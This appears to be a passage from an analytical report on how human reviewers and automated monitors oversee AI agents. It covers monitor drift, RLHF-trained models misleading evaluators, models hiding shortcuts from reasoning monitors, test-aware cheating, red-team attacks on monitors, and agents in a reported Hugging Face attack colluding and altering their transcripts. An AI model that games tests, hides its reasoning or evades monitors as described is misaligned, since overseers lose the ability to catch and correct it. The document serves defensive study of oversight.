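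Staff turnover can change a team's standards even if no individual's standards change. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices became more willing. The evidence for this difference was fairly weak (p = 0.04), but experts were consistently better at telling images with fractures from those without. If the same happened with agent transcripts, a company that replaced experienced reviewers with new ones would get more flags and worse judgement. A manager who looked only at the number of flags might think the team had become more vigilant.

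Comparing reviewers with one another will reveal some of these changes, but not a change that affects everyone. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students who knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority answer of seven students made the miss rate higher. The reason is easiest to see with three people who are each right with probability p and make independent errors:

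chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each person is right 48.9% of the time, the majority is right only 48.3% of the time. Extra votes make the majority more accurate when people are usually right, but less accurate when they are usually wrong.

### Changes to the monitor's model or instructions

Automated monitors avoid the fatigue and turnover of human reviewers, but their accuracy can change when suppliers update the underlying models. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes a system for labelling online content, found that detection rates varied between models by at least ten percentage points. It recommends staying on a fixed version of the model where possible and testing every update on a set of cases with known labels. Otherwise, a company that sees its flags double after an update can't tell whether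 its agents are behaving worse or its monitor is catching more.

Small changes to instructions can also have large effects. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one model creates test scenarios for another and a third model grades the result. The study used a panel of three graders. In one pairing, letting the scenario-writing model see transcripts from a related benchmark raised the average reward hacking score from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Across the experiment, most of the increase also appeared when the model saw only the benchmark's abstract. In another pairing, giving the scenario-writing model a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

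The models tested were the same throughout. Petri creates its own tests, so these figures don't show how much a monitor of live traffic would change. But a company that edited its auditor's instructions between two releases could easily mistake the effect of the edit for a change in the agent.

### New agents, tools and tasks

A monitor can also become less accurate when its own code and instructions stay the same. Some of the properties that monitors depend on are weakening faster than Taylor and colleagues expected. They measured, among other things, how much an agent needs to write down to solve a problem. According to a Chinese news account of their work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes.

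Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. A monitor that relies on this reasoning could therefore lose evidence when OpenAI upgrades its agent, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

Giving an agent new tools creates gaps in the criteria for judging its actions. Suppose a company lets its AI customer service agent start issuing refunds. A monitor can't use rules about deleting data or weakening security to identify unauthorised refunds, and reviewers won't have seen any examples. The company should write criteria for refunds and collect test cases before it switches the tool on.

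A monitor's alarm threshold can become unsuitable as tasks get longer. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 33% in a session of 100 checked actions to 70% in a session of 300, if errors are independent. Users will find the monitor much more annoying, even though its accuracy on each action hasn't changed.

Companies' attempts to improve their agents can change the mix of misbehavior that reviewers and monitors need to catch. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test infrastructure. A monitor tuned on the original runs would have learned mostly from web searches, which the new instructions had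 made less common.

Average figures can hide a shift like this. In an experiment on online comments, *DriftGuard* (2026) used one alarm for changes in the comments overall and another for changes in attacks on people's identity. The risk of missing toxic comments rose slightly, but only the identity alarm went off. A company should track its monitor's flags by type of task and misbehaviour, as well as in total.

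### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has described

Tracking known types of misbehaviour won't reveal a new one. The tool Hodoscope (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) helps people look for actions that are unusually common in one group of agent runs. The groups might be different models working on the same tasks, or the same model working on different tasks.

The tool first splits each transcript into actions. A language model describes each action in two short lines, leaving out details such as file names, so that similar actions in different projects get similar descriptions. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the tool uses these to place the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. It then calculates how distinctive each spot on the map is for a given group:

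distinctiveness = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A person looks at the most distinctive areas, opens a few of the actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to find a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, stood out for looking through the project's history, finding the original code, and copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

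A monitor might well have missed this. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, the model called it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after reading a report that described the flaw.

Hodoscope can also suggest an order in which to review actions. On a set of impossible coding tasks, where agents could pass only by cheating, the first clear case came at about the fourth action in its order, compared with the 91st under random sampling. On Commit0, it came at the first action, compared with the sixth. The researchers calculated these positions using fixed rules for detecting the cheating. They looked through the maps themselves, so the study doesn't show how often a company's reviewers would recognise a new problem.

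The method may miss a trick that all groups use equally often, or one that appears in a single run and so doesn't form a cluster. A company could compare a new agent with the one it replaced, or this month's actions with last month's. Many of the differences will be innocent, because a new agent may just work differently.

The researchers then used their findings to try to improve four monitors. They added six examples of cheating, with explanations, to the monitors' instructions and tested the monitors on the impossible coding tasks.

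| Monitor | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Detection rate without examples | Detection rate with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the examples raised GPT-4.1's detection rate but lowered the strongest monitor's by 28 percentage points, perhaps because it focused on the tricks in the examples and checked less for others. A company with a strong monitor would probably do better to add newly discovered tricks to its test set first, and to put them in the monitor's instructions only if doing so improves its score.

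### Agents that behave differently when tested

Test results may not carry over to live traffic if the agent can tell the two apart. In November 2026, the LessWrong author peralice reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

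This work took a couple of days and is, by its author's account, very tentative. The line was chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments, so the drop is probably larger than a typical hint would cause. But if a company's test environments gave similar hints, the company could greatly underestimate how often its agent cheats in real work. Its monitor's measured detection rate might be wrong too, because the cheating that remains in an obvious test may be easier or harder to spot than the cheating that disappears.

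Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on the author's wider benchmark also nearly led to a labelling mistake. The model's explanations made some runs that the automated graders had marked as cheating look like false alarms, but a closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the code. Anyone building a set of known cases should check the agent's claims against its actions before overruling a flag.

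Anthropic measures how often its models seem to notice that they are being tested. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that internal signals suggested this awareness had influenced a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this awareness changed the models' behaviour. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell how much to adjust the test results.

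Companies can reduce the problem by building their test sets from transcripts of real work. When they need to stage misbehaviour, they should copy the details of real sessions, including the dull ones, and remove anything that labels the environment as a test.

### A maintenance routine

The easiest check is to keep a fixed set of known cases and rerun the monitor on it after every change to its model, instructions, inputs or threshold. Because the cases stay the same, a lower score means the monitor has become worse at them. The company should look at individual cases as well as the total. If an updated monitor catches ten cases the old version missed but misses ten the old version caught, the detection rate stays the same, even though the monitor may no longer be able to spot one kind of misbehaviour.

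The labels also need updating when policies change. *Case as Judge* (2026), a content moderation system, searches its library for cases that a new policy might affect and has moderators update their labels. Without this step, a company that tightened its rules would still score its monitor against the old labels and count correct decisions as errors.

A fixed set works less well for people, who may remember the cases, and it can't show how well either reviewers or monitors detect misbehavior by new agents. The company therefore needs to keep planting fresh cases based on recent traffic and incidents. If the monitor's score on the fixed set is steady but its detection rate on fresh cases falls, the likely cause is a change in the agents or their work, provided the new cases aren't harder. A falling rate among reviewers is harder to interpret, since their standards may also have changed. Giving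 some of the same fresh cases to people who review only occasionally could help show whether the agents or the reviewers' standards have changed.

Pairs of reviewers should also judge some of the same transcripts independently. *Case as Judge* had 20 senior moderators label its first cases and accepted a batch only if agreement exceeded 95%. That standard would be demanding for agent transcripts, but it can be misleadingly easy to meet when misbehaviour is rare. Two reviewers who each flagged 1% of transcripts at random would agree on about 98% of them, because both would pass nearly everything.

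A better check uses a set of transcripts in which about half are suspicious, or a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Slater and colleagues' three AI graders scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on one such statistic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so AI graders disagree too. When reviewers disagree, a senior colleague should decide whether one of them made a mistake or the criteria are unclear.

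### Reading a sample of unflagged work

All of these checks depend on cases that someone has already found, invented or thought suspicious. To look for anything else, people have to read a random sample of the transcripts the monitor didn't flag.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find no misbehaviour. If a share r of all unflagged transcripts is bad, the chance of drawing 3,000 innocent ones is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

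r = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

For large samples with no bad cases, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts. This assumes that the readers recognise all the misbehaviour they see. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to about 1 in 500. The company can estimate the recognition rate by mixing planted cases into the sample without telling the readers. Finding one real case among the 3,000 would raise the original bound from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

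The imagined company has nearly 99,000 unflagged transcripts a day, so at a rate of 1 in 1,000, up to 99 bad ones could be getting through. Its monitor catches 8 a day, so a clean sample would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 7%, even though the true rate is 80%. Reviewers would need a clean sample of about 148,000 transcripts to show that no more than two bad ones get through each day. Reading them at ten minutes each would take nearly 25,000 hours, compared with 500 hours for the original 3,000.

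Random sampling is much better at finding a large new problem. If a new agent started misbehaving in 1 of every 500 unflagged transcripts, a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly include at least one case. The company can also sample more heavily where mistakes would do the most harm. If 5,000 unflagged sessions a day involve live databases, finding no misbehavior in a sample of 3,000 of them would suggest that at most about five cases a day are missed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* suggests dividing the sample this way, or combining several days' results, when violations are rare.

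### How often to check

The company should rerun the fixed set after every change. How often to run the other checks depends on how quickly overseers drift, and there is little evidence about that for agents. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes an AI judge in a different field. Every week, its developers compared its ratings of a fresh sample with people's ratings. The judge passed if it differed from the human raters no more than they differed from one another. It passed every week of a large online trial, including on newly added titles, where its developers thought an old threshold was most likely to fail.

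This is reassuring, but it covers only one judge on one fairly stable task. The weekly reading still turned up gaps in the criteria that the agreement scores didn't show. The pass mark also becomes more lenient when people disagree more, which is reasonable if that week's cases are hard but not if half the raters are new.

For monitors of agents, the most useful missing evidence is detection rates on the same cases, measured over many months and several model updates. The studies of human reviewers by Anthropic and by Shenoy and colleagues covered only short periods. *Habituation at the Gate* found that approval rates rose with experience, which could mean that reviewers had become careless or that the agents' code had improved. Monthly results on fresh planted cases, reported separately for new and experienced reviewers, would help show which explanation is right and what happens when staff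 leave.

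## How each holds up when an agent tries to hide

Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections come from agents that weren't hiding anything. Those rates don't carry over to an agent that hides its actions, because it will try to leave evidence only where it thinks nobody will look.

An overseer's detection rate is an average over different kinds of misbehaviour, weighted by how common each kind is:

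overall detection rate = sum over all kinds of (share of cases × detection rate for that kind)

Suppose an agent could do the same damage in ten ways, and a monitor always catches nine of them and never the tenth. If agents do the damage by accident, in all ten ways equally often, the monitor catches 90% of cases. An agent that wants to do the damage and knows which way the monitor misses will use it every time, so the monitor catches none of that agent's attempts.

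An agent can learn to exploit a gap in oversight without knowing the gap exists. This can happen when training rewards whatever an overseer lets through, whether the overseer is human or automated.

### People and persuasive answers

Developers often train language models on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, build a second model that predicts those ratings, and train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people's ability to judge the answers.

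The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer or ten for a program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether a model had produced an output before or after the training.

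| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The outputs barely became more correct, but people approved more of them. On the questions, the share of wrong outputs that people caught fell from 59% to 35% with one reward and from 53% to 30% with the other. With the first reward, people made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

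Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. In the programming task, evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward matched individual evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively). The model learned to pass the checks that people usually made, which left more of its errors in places they didn't check.

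The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. Hired reviewers would usually have longer, but they may have far more to read. The models were tiny by current standards and produced wrong answers, not harmful actions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that approval can diverge from correctness than of how far the two would diverge today.

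A plausible explanation can also mislead someone who is looking for cheating. In a newer case, peralice nearly accepted Claude Fable 5.2's false account of its code and overruled correct flags. The account was easier to believe because the model had shown almost no cheating in most of the test environments, and peralice had seriously considered that Anthropic might have solved the problem.

Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, which had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. The probe did no better than chance on errors that emerged from ordinary training. A company that tested its monitor only on planted deception could therefore badly overestimate how well it would detect misleading work that nobody had planned.

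### Training against a monitor

Developers can use a monitor's flags in training too, by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the monitor flags a run:

reward = task score − penalty if flagged

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task scores 0.4 on average, a cheating attempt scores 1, and the penalty for flagged cheating is 1. Cheating then earns 0 if the monitor flags it and 1 if it doesn't. If the monitor catches a share d of the cheating, the average reward for cheating is 1 − d, so honest work earns more on average only when d is above 60%. Even then, the agent can earn more by cheating in whichever way the monitor catches least often, so training on this reward discourages visible cheating but encourages cheating that the monitor misses.

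Google saw a similar result when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%.

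If the signs in the solutions tracked the true number of shortcuts, there would have been 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Cheating had increased, and unmentioned cheating had roughly quadrupled. But a monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported a small improvement, and one that counted suspicious words would have reported a large one.

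This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. The rise in cheating may have had other causes, since models can learn to cheat during training without any penalty on their reasoning. The evidence is better that the penalty made the model stop mentioning its shortcuts. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. A model could also stop mentioning shortcuts without intending to hide them, but a monitor loses the same evidence either way.

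A developer that trains an agent against one monitor needs a different monitor to measure the result. If both monitors use the same underlying model, they probably miss many of the same things, so the agent may learn to get past the second while training against the first. Companies that buy agents usually don't control how the agents are trained, but they could ask the developer what it penalised during training.

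Written reasoning can become less dependable without any such penalty. Forkast, a news site, reports that a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. According to TNW (2026), Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. According to the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI denies that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change, which it links to growing capability.

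Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had even stronger control over its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet. The ability to control reasoning doesn't show that a model uses it to mislead. But a company can't treat innocent-looking reasoning as strong evidence of innocence if the model could easily have written it while misbehaving. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Reasoning is often the main clue that a model is sandbagging.

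### Attacking a monitor to find its gaps

Developers can look for a monitor's gaps by hiring someone to attack it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's monitor this way in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, using three sets of cases that covered broad failures, data theft and threats to safety. It then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and some recommendations.

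Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on more attacks, which Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both the attacks shared with Anthropic and the unseen ones, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

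The unseen attacks matter most here, because Anthropic could have improved the score on the shared ones by teaching the monitor to recognise them. If the monitor had initially missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks, after the changes it would have caught about 6 of those 12 but missed about 2 that it had caught before, for a total of 8 missed. That is close to the overall figure, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied.

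The test doesn't show how well the monitor would do against someone who studied the new version and looked for new gaps. The unseen attacks came from the same company as the shared ones, so the two sets may have been similar. Anthropic also doesn't say whether hardening raised the false-alarm rate, although the information added during hardening could plausibly have helped the monitor tell good actions from bad ones.

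The 7% miss rate comes from attacks Apollo designed to find failures, so, as Anthropic points out, it isn't the monitor's miss rate on live traffic either. The live rate could be higher, even though the attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted. Blatantly malicious actions can be easier to recognise than a well-meant action that goes slightly beyond what the user allowed, and Anthropic's earlier test on real overeager actions had a miss rate of 17%. The real mix of misbehaviour is unknown, but if overreach made up 95% of it and attacks like Apollo's made up 5%, the overall miss rate would be 16.5%.

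In a second test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection attacks on agents in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running with the monitor, but only about 2 of 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded without it, so the monitor had almost nothing to prevent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows more clearly what monitoring can add. In the same test, its automatic reviewer cut successful attacks from 137 to 42 of 720 attempts (19.03% to 5.83%). OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. An outsider was deceiving the agent in these scenarios, so the results also provide little evidence about an agent that chooses to deceive its overseers.

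Attack tests can cover the system around a monitor as well as the monitor's judgement. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in October 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The article also reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but that METR hasn't evaluated the fixes.

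### AI reading AI after the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face let investigators see how well AI could review agents that had really misbehaved. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, some of them impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how the exercises were scored.

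METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading and pick out passages for people to inspect.

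The analysis agents made mistakes that took a while to find. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of data that didn't exist. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages in total and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR's staff tried to check this work by hand, but the messages and fragments of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, so they often had to trust the agents' account.

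The worst problem for oversight was that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive.

METR then asked a second analysis agent to review the same behaviour. The second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from other agents on the message board. Those agents had no authority to approve anything, so the second review made the account less accurate.

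METR found no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but it couldn't be sure. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, so investigators were using Sol to judge conduct its own copies had taken part in. METR worried that reading the transcripts might make Sol more inclined to side with the agents in them. OpenAI had restricted access to the model behind most of the other agents, so the investigators couldn't question it.

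Agents had also altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. METR's automated search missed some of these alterations, including changes made by the agent that had started the main message board. The alterations METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A person or monitor that judges only the transcript can't find out what really happened where the transcript is false. METR could at least check whether the collection was complete, by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages from the message board back to the transcripts of the agents that had sent them.

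The agents expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, although OpenAI's set-up didn't include such a check. Wherever they explained why they wanted to alter the record, the reason was to fool that scorer, not people. They seem to have left their written reasoning alone, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it, and much of what METR learned about their motives came from that reasoning. Evidence that agents don't expect anyone to use is especially valuable, but later agents may well learn from published accounts that investigators use it.

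METR thinks a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But nobody had that much time, and without AI the investigation would have covered only a small fraction of the evidence.

### Shared blind spots and trust

Adding copies of a monitor helps only if they miss different things. If three monitors each miss 20% of misbehaviour and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of it (0.2³), but the figure stays at 20% if they make the same errors. Real monitors fall between these extremes. In the research audits by Shenoy and colleagues, even giving the same model different instructions turned up extra flaws. But different instructions can't be relied on to remove a tendency that comes from training, such as Sol's bias in the agent's favour.

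Shared blind spots are most dangerous when an agent repeats the same trick. In that case, a group of mediocre reviewers could expose something that a much better monitor would keep missing. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour overall but never catches one particular trick. An agent could use that trick 20 times without being flagged. If 20 different people each reviewed one of those attempts, with a 20% chance of noticing the trick and independent errors, the chance that all of them would miss it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

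People's errors aren't fully independent either. Wen and colleagues' evaluators tended to make similar checks, so two simple tests could imitate them well, and Anthropic's testers did worse on the commands that its monitor had missed. If a trick exploits something most people do, such as trusting a confident explanation, having many reviewers helps less. Reviewers who work the same long shifts may also get tired and start approving actions at the same time.

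Companies can vary their monitors by using models from different developers or by changing what each one reads, for example by withholding the agent's explanations from some of them. Human reviewers can try something similar by checking the agent's actions before reading its summary, but once they have read a convincing summary, they can't easily ignore it.

Trust is a separate problem from accuracy. A human reviewer may be careless or persuaded, but seldom has a reason to side with the agent. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its goals or its assumptions about what is acceptable. If those led it to protect the agent, it could deliberately give a false report. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Hugging Face investigation. A company could reduce the risk by using a monitor from another developer or an older model it has better reason to trust, though an older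 model might miss more.

Planted cases show whether a monitor can recognise misbehaviour, but they give less assurance that it will always report it, because a capable model may be able to tell planted cases from real ones. Fable 5.2 cheated far less when its instructions said the environment was a test, and a monitor could conceivably be more honest when it recognises a test. Human reviewers may recognise planted cases too, but a company can ask them how they reached a decision and check the answer against what they opened and how long they spent on the case.

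Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, observes that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. Efroni instead builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that a program can check whether an agent has taken one without relying on a person's or model's judgement. No explanation from the agent can change the result. A company could use runs from such tasks to measure how often a persuasive agent gets past the company's reviewers and monitor, at least when the agent takes the built-in shortcuts.

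## Combining monitors and reviewers in a triage system

Monitors raise too many false alarms, and people can read only a small fraction of what agents produce, so OpenAI and Anthropic both use monitors to select which of their own agents' transcripts people review. This triage can take several forms. All save reviewers' time, but most miss some misbehaviour.

### One monitor and a team of reviewers

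In the simplest design, a monitor reads every transcript after the session ends, and a reviewer decides whether each transcript the monitor flags contains misbehaviour. Confirmed cases go to someone who can act on them, for example by withdrawing the agent's access or restoring deleted files.

At the imagined company, the monitor flags 8 of each day's 10 bad transcripts, along with about 1,000 innocent ones. Reviewers never see the 2 bad transcripts it misses. If they recognise 60% of the bad transcripts they open, they will confirm 4.8 of the 8 flagged ones on average.

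A bad case has to get through every stage to be caught, so the detection rates multiply:

share caught = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

Here d₁ is the first stage's detection rate, d₂ is the second stage's detection rate on the cases the first stage passed to it, and so on. The formula doesn't assume that the stages make independent errors, because each rate already takes the earlier stages into account. A company that tests its monitor and its reviewers separately and then multiplies their detection rates is assuming independence, and that assumption may be wrong.

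In Anthropic's tester study, people did worse on the commands that the monitor missed, so reviewers who saw only the commands it flagged would get easier cases and do slightly better than their overall score suggests. They could do worse than that score if software handled the obvious cases itself and sent them only the doubtful ones.

In the same study, letting either the tester or the monitor stop a command would have raised the detection rate slightly above the monitor's own 89%. Stopping a command only when both chose to block it would have caught just 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13%. The testers didn't know what the monitor had decided, and a warning that it had flagged a command would probably have made them more careful. But a reviewer who can only confirm or clear a monitor's flags can reduce false alarms, not raise the detection rate.

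### Adding more monitors before the person

A company can put a slower, more expensive monitor between its first monitor and its reviewers. Suppose the imagined company's second monitor rereads the 1,008 flagged transcripts and passes on 85% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. Reviewers then recognise 60% of the real cases they receive and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms.

| | Real cases a day | Innocent cases a day | Share that are real |
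|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Kept by the second monitor | 6.8 | 50 | 12% |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% |

Reviewers now open about 57 transcripts a day instead of 1,008, and roughly one in eight of those they open contains misbehaviour. The whole system catches 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 41% of the misbehaviour, or about 4 of the original 10 cases, even though each part has a detection rate of at least 60%.

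Without the second monitor, reviewers would confirm more cases (4.8) if they still recognised 60% of the misbehaviour in a pile nearly 18 times as large, where fewer than one transcript in a hundred contains any. If the larger pile lowered their recognition rate below 51%, the company would catch more with the second monitor. A drop of that size seems likely because people's attention declines when targets are rare and sessions are long, though nobody has measured it for agent transcripts.

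Because the rates multiply, perfecting the stage with the lowest rate would increase the total catch the most. Perfect reviewers would raise the company's daily catch from 4.1 to 6.8. A perfect first monitor would raise it only to 5.1, and a perfect second monitor to 4.8.

As of October 2026, OpenAI listed a longer chain for monitoring its internal agents, with four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A human response follows. The order makes sense because probes use little enough compute to run on everything, while an investigative agent may take many steps on a single case, which is practical only if few cases reach it.

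However, a long chain works well only if each stage misses very little. If a case had to pass through five stages and each caught 90% of the misbehaviour that reached it, the system would catch 59% overall. To catch 90% overall, each stage would have to catch about 98%. The early stages therefore need low thresholds, and the later ones must remove the resulting false alarms. The system would miss less if cases could also enter the chain partway along, for instance when an employee reports something odd directly to the people who respond.

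### Auditing only some actions

A first stage takes the least compute when it uses fixed rules to decide which actions a language model should examine. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses this approach. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing a certain pattern, and others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something outside. When a rule matches, the system pauses the action while a language model reads the preceding steps and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

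The researchers started with a single broad rule and had a model propose revisions based on the harmful runs the system had missed and the harmless ones it had flagged. They then tested the revised rules on 149 recorded runs of agents doing office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
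| Rules before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tuning made a large difference, and the finished system used 69% fewer tokens than checking everything. It missed ten unsafe runs that the full check caught, but caught three that the full check missed. In five of the ten, no rule fired on the action that mattered. One of these actions was a software upgrade, and two were browser clicks, which the benchmark recorded by number, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the model examined the relevant actions but judged them too mildly or gave too few suspicious verdicts to flag the run.

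The savings were larger, at 82% and 86%, in two simulations with several agents working together, and the system still caught all ten attacks in each. But most of the savings came from harmless runs in which almost no rule fired, and the researchers suggest that future tests include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations. An agent that handles customer data all day would trigger the rules much more often. If nearly all of a company's work is harmless, the cost of such a system depends mainly on how often its rules fire on that work.

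Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did the checking, sometimes refused to read the record because of its safety training, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 depended on a refusal, and without those the detection rate could have been as low as 55.6%. Counting refusals as flags worked well here, since 14 of the 15 runs with a refusal were unsafe, but a company whose agents do security work might get many refusals on legitimate tasks.

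The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs, or 24%. Even at the lower rate of 5.9%, the imagined company would get about 5,900 false alarms a day.

A company that copied the method would need to change what it optimises. Zhang and colleagues accepted a revision only if it improved this score:

score = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (token cost / starting token cost)

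The score gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms. That is reasonable when about half the runs are unsafe, as they were in the tests. At the imagined company, one more point of detection would catch one more unsafe run every ten days, while one more point of false alarms would add about 1,000 flags a day. Tuning with the original score could easily produce a system that flags more runs than anyone has time to review.

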